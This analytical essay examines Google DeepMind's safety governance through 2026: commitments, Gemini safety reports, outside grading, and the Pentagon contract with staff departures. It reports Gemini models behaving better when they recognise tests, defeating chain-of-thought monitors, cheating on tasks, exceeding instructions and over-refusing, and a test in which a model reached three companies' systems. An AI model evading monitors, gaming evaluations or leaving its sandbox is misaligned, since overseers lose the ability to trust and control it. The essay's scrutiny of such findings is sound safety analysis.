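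Shah went further in his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that companies should not make firm safety commitments at all. He used "commitment" to mean a public statement that a company will do something in future and will not change its mind. His first reason was that researchers change their minds, so a commitment can bind a company to something later seen as a mistake. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted developers to put more writing about alignment into a model's training data, so that the model could help with alignment research. The prevailing opinion is now close to the opposite, because such writing might teach a model to play the part of a malicious AI, or tell a misaligned model about the safeguards it would have to evade.

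Shah's second reason is that the promise would not bind the company, which could change it by publishing another blog post. He pointed to Anthropic, whose first policy of this kind used the word "commit" freely. Later versions replaced much of that wording with weaker language. He thought the original wording was a mistake and Anthropic was right to change it. After the interview, Anthropic released a third version that mostly dropped the word.

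He also thinks Google is more trustworthy because it is careful about what it promises. He said the company is "very paranoid about commitments" and asks itself whether it can keep doing anything it announces, so the public gets a more accurate picture of what it will do. There is some evidence for this. The modest target set in 2024 was to have the framework working by early 2025, and in February 2025 Google's *Responsible AI* reported that the company had built it into the process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, though nobody outside Google had checked how thoroughly.

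Wiblin put the critics' answer to him. People bind themselves because they expect to be tempted later, and a company may be tempted when a competitor has just released a better model. Commitments also let other companies know what to expect, which could make a race less intense. And outsiders who do not know Shah or his colleagues have to ask for something specific, because they cannot campaign for a company to "do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be".

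The training data example does not really rebut this answer, because it concerns a research method, and opinions about methods should change with the evidence. The critics mostly want promises about outcomes, such as not releasing a model above a critical level until its safeguards work, and it is harder to imagine new research that would make such a promise harmful. Anthropic's history can also support either side. Its promises did not bind the company, but they were plainly worded, so everyone could see when it withdrew them. Google's change from "would put on hold" to "may involve" was much harder to notice.

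Shah would prefer outside evaluators to written rules, because a rule cannot adapt and a clever organisation will find a way round it. The evaluators would have deep access to the companies, follow the details for years and publish what they found. This would be close to the way central banks supervise commercial banks. Until that was politically possible, he favoured detailed public scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on how well they guard against catastrophic risks.

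But evaluators can only inspect what a company lets them see, unless a law requires more. Wiblin therefore suggested that a company could at least commit to giving qualified outsiders access. Shah thought this was better than most commitments but saw ways it could go wrong. Tests for weapons risks produce dangerous information, and an outside evaluator may guard it less well than Google does. Each additional person who knows how Google trains its models also makes a leak more likely. These are real difficulties, but the company still decides how closely anyone may examine it.

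### Who decides on a release

On paper, committees hold the power to approve. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the response plan goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how well the company is carrying out the framework. Version 2.0 does not list the councils' members or specify what happens if two councils disagree.

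ASAT has no veto. Shah told 80,000 Hours that its role was advisory, and that if a decision-maker such as Pichai disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would count. If Shah thought a model should not be released, he would tell Dragan. If she agreed, she would recommend against the launch to the next level up. Since Kavukcuoglu took charge in August 2026, such a warning would probably reach the executive responsible for developing Gemini.

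Shah disliked the question about a veto because it assumes that a safety team and its company are enemies. He thought a company could not work well that way, and saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. His view also has practical support, since engineers who know that a colleague can block their project have a reason to tell that colleague less. A veto might also achieve little, because a chief executive could replace whoever used it.

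The people who ask about a veto, however, are thinking of a chief executive who has the right information, understands the risk and wants to launch anyway. Better advice cannot help in that case. An independent testing team with direct access to the company's leaders, as Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023, would not have a veto either, but its warnings would not have to go through a manager who was also helping to build the product.

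Shah also differs from the 2023 paper on when to test. Shevlane and colleagues thought a minimum testing period before release might be needed, while Shah believes the field puts too much weight on tests just before a launch. A company wants to release a finished model as soon as it can, so these tests have to be quick. His team can ask for more time, but "not an infinite amount". He would rather rely on a thorough test of the previous model, or one from a month earlier, together with a safety margin. This works for abilities, which tend to grow steadily. He made an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, because small changes in training can alter it a great deal between versions.

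Google DeepMind already has a stricter rule for some present-day harms. Before any launch, Shah said, it tests whether the model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence, and it does not launch the model if the results are bad enough. This is evidence that the company can let a test stop a product. It is also an easier case, because the tests are quick and a failure would embarrass Google within days.

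### From one small team to the whole company

ASAT was proud in 2024 that a small team had led the strategy for all of Google. It thought this breadth was the main difference from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it described as having to cover little more than a single chatbot and a service for programmers. Google puts its models into many products, each with its own managers, so every rule needs the agreement of far more people.

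By 2026 partner teams had written the research behind the tests for manipulation and cyberattacks, and ASAT had contributed the tests for stealth and situational awareness. ASAT had also worked with the research group Epoch AI on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. Shah and Farquhar say the index helps in deciding which models to assess first. They credit the framework with keeping Google aware of severe risks and with starting work on safeguards well before anybody needed them. The claim about an early start is plausible for the probes, because starting such a complex change late would have left the models unprotected for longer.

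This spread reduces control over the framework, because a reorganisation elsewhere in Google can now affect it without changing ASAT. The AI Responsibility team, for example, has moved to global affairs. The team's weapons tests cover one of the framework's main risk areas, so some of the evidence the councils depend on may now come from the company's lobbying division.

### What the merger contributed

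Before April 2023, DeepMind's safety researchers had no comparable procedure for Google's products. They could advise their own laboratory, but Google was preparing Bard elsewhere. Three years later, their threat models and tests were part of the process for releasing Gemini. This fits the prediction that a safety team's methods will become company rules if the team works close to the product. It is stronger evidence than a rise in headcount because the framework has changed what other teams at Google have to do.

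Competitors developed similar frameworks without a merger, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind cited them in its own. By March 2025, Meta, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic also had frameworks (METR, 2025), and several of these companies were much smaller than Google. The frameworks differ in design. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on the first version, points out that Google and OpenAI rate separate abilities while Anthropic assesses the model as a whole. But they share a basic method, and Google would very probably have adopted some version of it whatever had happened to DeepMind.

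The merger may have had more influence on who wrote Google's framework. Shah and Farquhar worked on the first version, under leaders who included Hassabis and Legg, and the section on misalignment reflects what their team had studied for years. If DeepMind had stayed separate, it could have written the same section for its own models, but someone else would have decided whether it applied to Google's models.

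## How Google reported on the safety of Gemini models

Google's staff follow the Frontier Safety Framework internally, and outsiders learn the results only when Google publishes them. The date of publication matters almost as much as the content, because if a safety document comes out weeks after a launch, people have already used the model without it and critics can no longer influence the decision to release. Safety staff can finish the document only after the last tests, when product teams are most impatient, so late or sparse documents are a likely sign of product pressure.

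Google's record improved over three flagship models:

| Model | Public access | Date of safety documents | What Google published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | Mid-April 2025 | A six-page model card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | A model card and a separate framework report |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 for selected cyber defenders, 13 October for paying users | October 2026 | A 14-page model card and a 217-page report |

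### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. The card appeared about three weeks later, and an AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome".

The first card gave no results from the Frontier Safety Framework, although Google had revised the framework only seven weeks before the launch. Readers could not learn how the model had done in tests of whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This omission was significant because a jump in the Gemini 2.5 models' cyber ability led Google to speed up its work on safeguards.

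Google kept revising the card. In the 9 May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report for each family of models and said the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. General availability means roughly that a company considers a product finished and supports it for business customers. On 9 May, Google was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, more than six weeks after the public had started to use it.

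In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other companies had signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to be open about how they assess severe risks and whether outsiders take part in the assessments. Google replied that the model it released in March 2025 had been experimental.

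This answer has some merit. Developers change an experimental model often, so a long report on it might be out of date within weeks, and the label warns users to expect faults. But a model's ability to help an attacker does not depend on its label. The label also lets Google choose its own deadline. The first card was three weeks late if we count from the day the public got access, but early if we count from general availability. A rule that tied the report to public access, whatever the company called the model, would remove the ambiguity.

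Google's practice was already changing by the time of the complaint. That summer it offered its highest-paying subscribers Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. A model card was already available when *AI 128 Four Hours Until Probably Not the Apocalypse*, a newsletter issue, covered the launch. In the card, Google accepted that the model might have reached a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also reported that the model followed instructions 10 per cent less well because it refused too many requests.

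### The framework report on Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 together with several new products, including a coding tool and an agent that sorts emails. The Gemini app already had 650 million monthly users. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the laboratory's chief technology officer, said that developers and product teams worked so closely that they were ready to launch together as soon as the model was complete (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*). This closeness helps Google commercially but leaves safety staff little time between the final version of a model and its launch. Rohin Shah prefers to test earlier versions thoroughly and allow a safety margin, which suits such a schedule.

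Kavukcuoglu also told Albergotti that Google did a lot of testing inside and outside the company, but that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". Relying on users is reasonable for faults such as clumsy answers, which Google can correct after people complain, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, because a person who discovers that it can has no reason to tell Google.

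Google covered weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The report also takes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google derived its thresholds from threat models, as its Frontier Safety Framework prescribes, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level.

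A reader could now compare that conclusion with at least an outline of the reasoning. However, the method does not cover dangers that nobody at Google foresees, because there is no threshold or test for them, and fuller reporting cannot change that.

### The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that Google's next flagship model was "rolling out soon". The first users were organisations in Google's Fairwind Program, which gives trusted cyber defenders early access. The Indian Express reported that Google limited access because the model's cyber abilities could be dangerous if misused, and that Google said it would use early testers' feedback to improve the safeguards.

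Wider access began 13 days later, on 13 October, when Sundar Pichai announced that paying developers, businesses and subscribers could use the model, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026). The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) gave Google's public account of the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The full safety report is dated October 2026, so the first defenders had the model before the report came out.

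Ordinary users no longer had to wait three weeks after a launch for an account of the model's safety. But publishing the report on launch day gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than seven hours, without checking any of its claims.

The restricted period is some of the best public evidence that concern about severe harm can slow a Gemini release. Google was in a hurry. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes months of delays, and Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June. Waiting two more weeks to begin general sales had a small but real cost.

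It is less clear whose concern it was. Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The Indian Express thinks the company wanted to avoid the kind of dispute that Anthropic had with the government over its Mythos models. Google's safety staff, its lawyers, or both may have asked for the delay. An early release to defenders is also good publicity for a product that Google wants to sell to security teams.

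Vetted members of Fairwind receive Argon without its cyber guardrails, CNA reports, because defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers. On 13 October, Google announced that it would admit hundreds more partners. Wider access probably helps organisations find their own weaknesses before criminals do, but every new partner is another place from which access could leak.

### The thresholds that Google could not rule out

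The report's executive summary contains Google's most serious admission about a Gemini model so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduces the passage in his review. Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

- the first critical level for cyberattacks
- the first critical level for weapons, in this case for biological information that could contribute to severe harm
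- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight unless the company took further measures

"Unmitigated" refers to the model without its safeguards, which is not the version most customers use, and "approaching" means less than reaching. Google therefore wrote that its tests no longer proved Argon was well short of the level at which its ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon would be a concern. It did not write that Argon could give such help.

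That is still a large change in two years. In August 2024 ASAT was confident that it could rule out extreme risk from Gemini 1.5. Google could then argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous even if every safeguard failed, whereas with Argon it has to argue that the safeguards work.

Google uses several layers of safeguards. Mowshowitz lists filters on the training data, classifiers that check requests, probes, chain-of-thought monitors, and action against the accounts of people who misuse the model. The case for releasing Argon now rests partly on ASAT's research on probes and chain of thought, as one would expect if closeness to Gemini helps safety research.

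Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this defence is, because Google describes much of it only vaguely. Mowshowitz attributes the vagueness to trade secrets. Some vagueness also protects the public, since a full description would help attackers. A possible compromise is to let outside testers examine the safeguards and publish their verdict without the details.

Google used outside testers. The Google DeepMind report has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but each is only about a page long. That is enough space for the main results and perhaps the testers' general approach, but hardly enough for a reader to judge whether the testers had sufficient time, the right version of the model and the freedom to report what they found.

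### Alignment results

Loss of control is the largest part of the report's account of severe risk. It takes up at least 30 pages, compared with about 12 for weapons, 7 for cyberattacks and 15 for manipulation. A year earlier, Google had still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. ASAT's researchers had studied loss of control since long before the merger.

Google added three assessments for Argon. First, staff assessed how far Google DeepMind had automated its own AI research. They found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI now does parts of the work with people still involved. Second, they assessed the risk of people losing control of the model and set out the assumptions behind their judgement. Third, they examined Argon's alignment, including whether it cheats on tasks or exceeds its instructions.

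Many of the everyday results were good. Argon made up information less than a third as often as an earlier Gemini model, and was less likely to press on with a task it could not do. It also resisted most attempts at prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. Mowshowitz thinks its resistance may be among the best of any model.

Two other results make the good ones harder to interpret. Argon recognises much more often than its predecessors that it is taking a test. A model that behaves better under observation will then appear to improve even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of tasks when it thinks they are real and on 1 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, researchers will measure a cheating rate of

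0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

If a later version recognises 80 per cent of the tests, they will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

Measured cheating has fallen by more than half, but the rate for customers is still 5 per cent. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, since ASAT had found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test. Mowshowitz writes that the evidence on Argon points in both directions. He quotes written reasoning in which the model rejected an act of sabotage because it would make the model a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The outcome was safe, but the stated reason would not apply to a model that was confident nobody was studying it.

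The other awkward result is that Argon, whose chain of thought is readable by default, could often defeat monitoring of it when it had a motive to do so. Evading monitoring made the model worse at hard tasks. This supports Shah's argument that current models have to write down long reasoning, and it suggests that monitors are most reliable when a harmful plan is difficult and give less protection against harm that requires little thought.

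Google writes that it avoids training its models directly against its monitors. If developers punished a model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while it continued to behave badly. Google therefore gives up an easy source of training data, the monitors' output. It also urges other companies to preserve readable reasoning.

### Comparisons and unexplained scores

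Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating. Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and his most specific complaint was that it chose whichever comparison favored Argon. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

For example, on a hypothetical test where higher scores are better, Argon might score 80, 3.8 Flash 75 and 3.1 Pro 85. A table that compared Argon only with Flash would show a five-point improvement, but a customer moving from 3.1 Pro would get a model that scored five points lower. Google may have had an innocent reason for the omission, such as not having run every older model on every new test, but a blank cell in a full table would have made that clear.

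Mowshowitz also found many scores that he could not interpret because Google had not explained what they measured. In the model card, Google states that the results of its red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) "satisfied required launch thresholds", but it does not give the thresholds, so readers learn only that the model met a standard Google set itself. Mowshowitz also thought the report's table of capability levels was sloppy and confusing, which is a serious fault because most readers will look at that table first.

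He worries more broadly about holistic assessment, in which staff run various tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one whose leaders only want to look safe. He considered the three leading laboratories' decisions reasonable so far. But readers have to trust the people making the judgement, and Anca Dragan, who helped write Google's public account of Argon's safety, was also helping to lead Gemini's post-training by late 2025. She therefore knew the model unusually well and had a stake in its reputation.

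Mowshowitz worked from Google's own documents and could not rerun its tests. He can show that Google presented some results selectively, but a fairer presentation might have led to the same conclusion about whether to release the model.

### Four models in seven weeks

In late October 2026, Google gave selected cyber defenders Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model than Argon, which had been its best. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports Carbon's wider release in November. Google also released Gemini 4 Neon that month. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks and that Neon replaced Argon.

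At that speed, a long report may describe a model that customers are about to stop using. Much of Argon's report probably still applied, since Google built Carbon's safeguards on Argon's and said that Neon kept Carbon's level of protection. The alignment results are less likely to carry over because, as Shah has pointed out, small changes in training can greatly alter a model's tendency to do harm.

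For Carbon, Google released a set of encouraging figures, which Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) relays:

| Measure | Result for Carbon |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in internal tests | About half as many as Argon |
| Successful cheating on a programming benchmark | 0% |
| Attempted cheating on the same benchmark | 0.4% |
| Alerts about serious behaviour against instructions, in coding work at Google | Down by almost 80% |
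| Actions beyond the scope of the task | Down by 26% |
| Successful prompt injections on an outside company's benchmark | None, against 0.7% for Argon |

Several of these are relative changes with no starting figure, so an 80 per cent fall in alerts could mean a drop from 10 a month to 2 or from 10,000 to 2,000. Alerts may have fallen because Carbon misbehaved less or because the monitors caught less of its misbehaviour. Argon can defeat one kind of monitoring, so the second explanation is worth ruling out.

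A score of zero on the prompt injection benchmark also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the benchmark consisted of 1,000 attacks, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a million such attacks could let through as many as 3,000. A benchmark also contains only known attacks, and criminals can keep trying new ones.

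Google released Carbon, like Argon, to defenders first, but by November it had changed the order. According to *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google began rolling out Neon to paying users on the day it announced the model, and a special version for defenders was to follow within days. Google presented Neon as a balance between Carbon and a faster model, so a second restricted period may have seemed unnecessary. Even so, readers cannot assume that Argon's staged release is a settled practice.

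### A test that reached three companies

Google publishes model cards and safety reports when it releases a model, so it has no set time to report an accident that happens between launches. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the computer systems of three companies during a test. Google confirmed this in September, after a press report.

A company may have good reasons to delay news of this kind, such as needing time to find out what happened, warn the people affected and fix the weakness. Google's own Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, usually gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's confirmation came at least 90 days after the test. Google might eventually have disclosed the incident unprompted, but a journalist raised it first.

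The incident is evidence about how well Google controls its tests, as well as how open it is about them. A model can leave a test environment because its developers failed to seal it, even if the model has no aim of escaping. The Indian Express reports that Google, when it announced Argon, said it now isolates and seals such environments before high-risk training or testing begins. This is the right kind of measure, whether or not the incident prompted it.

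The case also shows that a count of safety documents would miss what a company leaves out. Google published longer and more timely reports on its models in 2026 than in 2025, but over the same period it withheld news of an event that outsiders would have wanted to know about when judging those reports.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside organisations also grade the companies. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a survey that five of the companies, including Google DeepMind, completed. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

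The four best companies scored as follows, on the American scale in which an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
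| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Google DeepMind got a C overall, the same grade as in the previous edition, in December 2025. OpenAI also got a C, but it was 0.02 points short of a C+, while Google DeepMind was 0.01 points above a C-. If one of the seven experts had been slightly harsher, Google DeepMind could have dropped to a C-.

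Google DeepMind did best in information sharing, which is a little surprising after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the area covers much more than model cards, including policies on a model's behaviour, incident reports and a company's position on regulation. The panel also credited Google DeepMind for extending the Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use.

These grades are informed opinions, not measurements. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Some are outspoken critics of the industry, such as David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The grades also depend partly on disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score worse than its practice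 deserves. Still, the ranking is more useful than the grades because the same panel judged all nine companies.

The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the industry's voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting. The softer wording on pauses in Google's framework is thus part of a wider pattern that includes companies that never went through a merger like DeepMind's.

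The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The May incident had happened by then, but Google had not yet confirmed it, and the report on Argon came out four months later. The Argon report could raise Google DeepMind's next grades for risk assessment and information sharing. It is less likely to help with governance, where the panel wants an executive risk officer, an independent audit and an explanation of which body inside Google can stop a release without its executives' agreement.

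## The Pentagon contract and the loss of safety staff

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini for classified work. That same day, hundreds of Google employees publicly asked the company to refuse. The dispute tested whether people who worry about the dangers of AI could change a commercial decision at Google. At least one safety researcher resigned over it, though nothing suggests that the agreement diverted staff or money from a safety team.

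### The end of the weapons pledge

Google adopted its first AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google abandoned the project, and its new principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". DeepMind had obtained its own promise on military use when Google bought it in 2014. In 2018 it also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as did Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean.

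Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the update cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. The principles still include human oversight, testing and respect for international law, but they no longer rule out any military use in advance.

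Google published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, making its procedure for severe risks more detailed as it gave up its clearest limit on customers. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant the values behind them, but outsiders could check only the list.

### The terms and the protests

The agreement amended Google's existing $200 million Pentagon contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). It allows the use of Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings, The Next Web reports. Under the agreement's wording, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But these limits are closer to advice than to binding rules because, according to NDTV's *Google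 DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents and some senior Google DeepMind researchers, signed the letter against classified work. Their central argument, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google has to trust the military with a model on a classified network, because these networks have no connection to the internet and Google cannot see what the military does there.

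AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports more than 600 signers. That is about 0.3 per cent of Google's workforce of nearly 195,000 and far fewer than signed the Maven petition. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day.

On 5 May, Google DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions. They wanted it to restore the old pledge and to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. Google rejected the request but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. By August the two sides were arguing over which employees the unions would represent, a person familiar with the talks told Nolan.

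Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says it reviews every public-sector contract against its principles and protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements with the Pentagon, so the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain is a poor explanation for Google's. After Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, which showed Google what might happen if it refused.

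Only two months earlier, in February 2026, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This is good evidence that the company's reviewers can stop a project, at least when its purpose is obvious. They have much less to review when a customer may use a general model for any lawful purpose without having to say which.

### What Alex Turner tried

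Alex Turner, a research scientist, worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years and left on 9 June 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the opposition inside the company. In January, after federal officers had killed two people, Turner began trying to end Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. He turned to military contracts in February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

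Turner reasoned that Google could do without 100 ordinary engineers but not without Dean, a leader of the Gemini project. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose an agreement without restrictions. He also asked Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and Dean did. In March *The New York Times* reported that some officials had become warier of Google, partly because its researchers had signed the brief. The campaign may have influenced the Pentagon for a while, though it did not stop Google.

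He then wrote a 25-page proposal for reviewing military contracts, partly during his holidays. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint a review body of seven people, two of them from Google's cloud business. It would examine contracts and advise Dean and Sundar Pichai in private, and it could delay an agreement by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn that he had done so from a yearly report. This is close to the advisory role that Rohin Shah prefers for safety staff, except that colleagues would know when executives had ignored the advice.

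When Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Google signed the agreement less than four weeks later. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he writes that the company never announced it internally. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas. That description fits the first reactions to the proposal but not the silence afterwards.

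Turner concludes that giving people with ethical concerns a "seat at the table" does not work, because such people failed to obtain a single binding condition. This goes somewhat further than his evidence. He did not see the negotiations, and he knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the agreement. The Pentagon had also given all its AI suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use", and Turner agrees that it would have rejected his terms. Google probably had to choose between signing and walking away, so the outcome shows only that any attempts to persuade it to walk away failed.

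### Safeguards on a closed network

Turner also thinks the agreement weakens protection against misaligned AI. Google's plan for detecting a deceptive model relies heavily on monitoring the model's chain of thought, and trained people have to review what the monitors find. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network. Turner does not want them to read military secrets, but he doubts that the military will have its own trained reviewers by default. A model that tried to evade human control would then have weak supervision and access to powerful decision-makers.

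Google describes the arrangement as API access, which normally means that customers send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Turner guesses that the servers are instead in a military data centre. This is plausible because, according to EconoTimes, Google Cloud said in 2025 that customers could use Gemini at the Top Secret level and that its hardware for isolated networks had military authorisation.

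Some of Google's safeguards would still work there. If developers have removed dangerous material from the training data, or trained Gemini to refuse certain requests, the effects stay in the model wherever it runs. But monitors and probes need someone at the site to run them and respond to alerts, and Google cannot ban users because it cannot see them. The military could build up the necessary expertise, perhaps with help from the US government's AI testing centre, as Turner hopes.

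This is a loss of influence over how a model is used, which is different from a cut in safety research. ASAT could have had as many researchers and chips in May 2026 as in April, and published as many papers, but its monitoring research would still protect fewer people if an important customer did not use it. Measures of team size and publication would not show that loss.

### The resignations over military work

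Four named people have left Google with military work as a stated reason:

| | Work at Google | Resignation | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | AI safety research at Google DeepMind | June 2026 | No binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance |
| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security | June 2026 | Pacifism, and the lack of internal debate |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Models that are not robust enough, and weak oversight |
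| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer at Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Work for the US and Israeli militaries |

Only Turner is known to have worked on a safety team. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori started at Google DeepMind on systems for routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to present military uses, not to a future AI that might turn against humanity. The BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

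The contract was one of several reasons Turner left. He had been thinking since February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he writes that he would probably have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed the contract. Dean left in August, after Turner had publicly criticised him for staying. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it with the Pentagon.

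### Departures from the safety teams

Few departures from the safety teams since the merger are publicly known. They include Geoffrey Irving and Turner, who became an independent researcher. Nicholas Carlini's departure counts only if security research is considered safety research. People also joined the teams after the merger, probably including Turner, since "more than two years" before June 2026 suggests that he joined after April 2023.

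Such a list is biased towards losses, because a well-known researcher who resigns may write an essay about it, while the hiring of a new engineer goes unreported. ASAT has published no growth figures since August 2024, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the 2026 departures shrank the team.

The best data on departures cover Google DeepMind's technical staff in general. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of specialists. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

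Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people at ten companies. The data covered research scientists, several kinds of engineer and other technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. The method may miss people who reveal little about their careers. Zeki gave no separate figure for safety researchers, and applying the general percentages to them would be risky. If a team of 50 lost four people in a year, a single move would change Anthropic's share of the departures by 25 percentage points.

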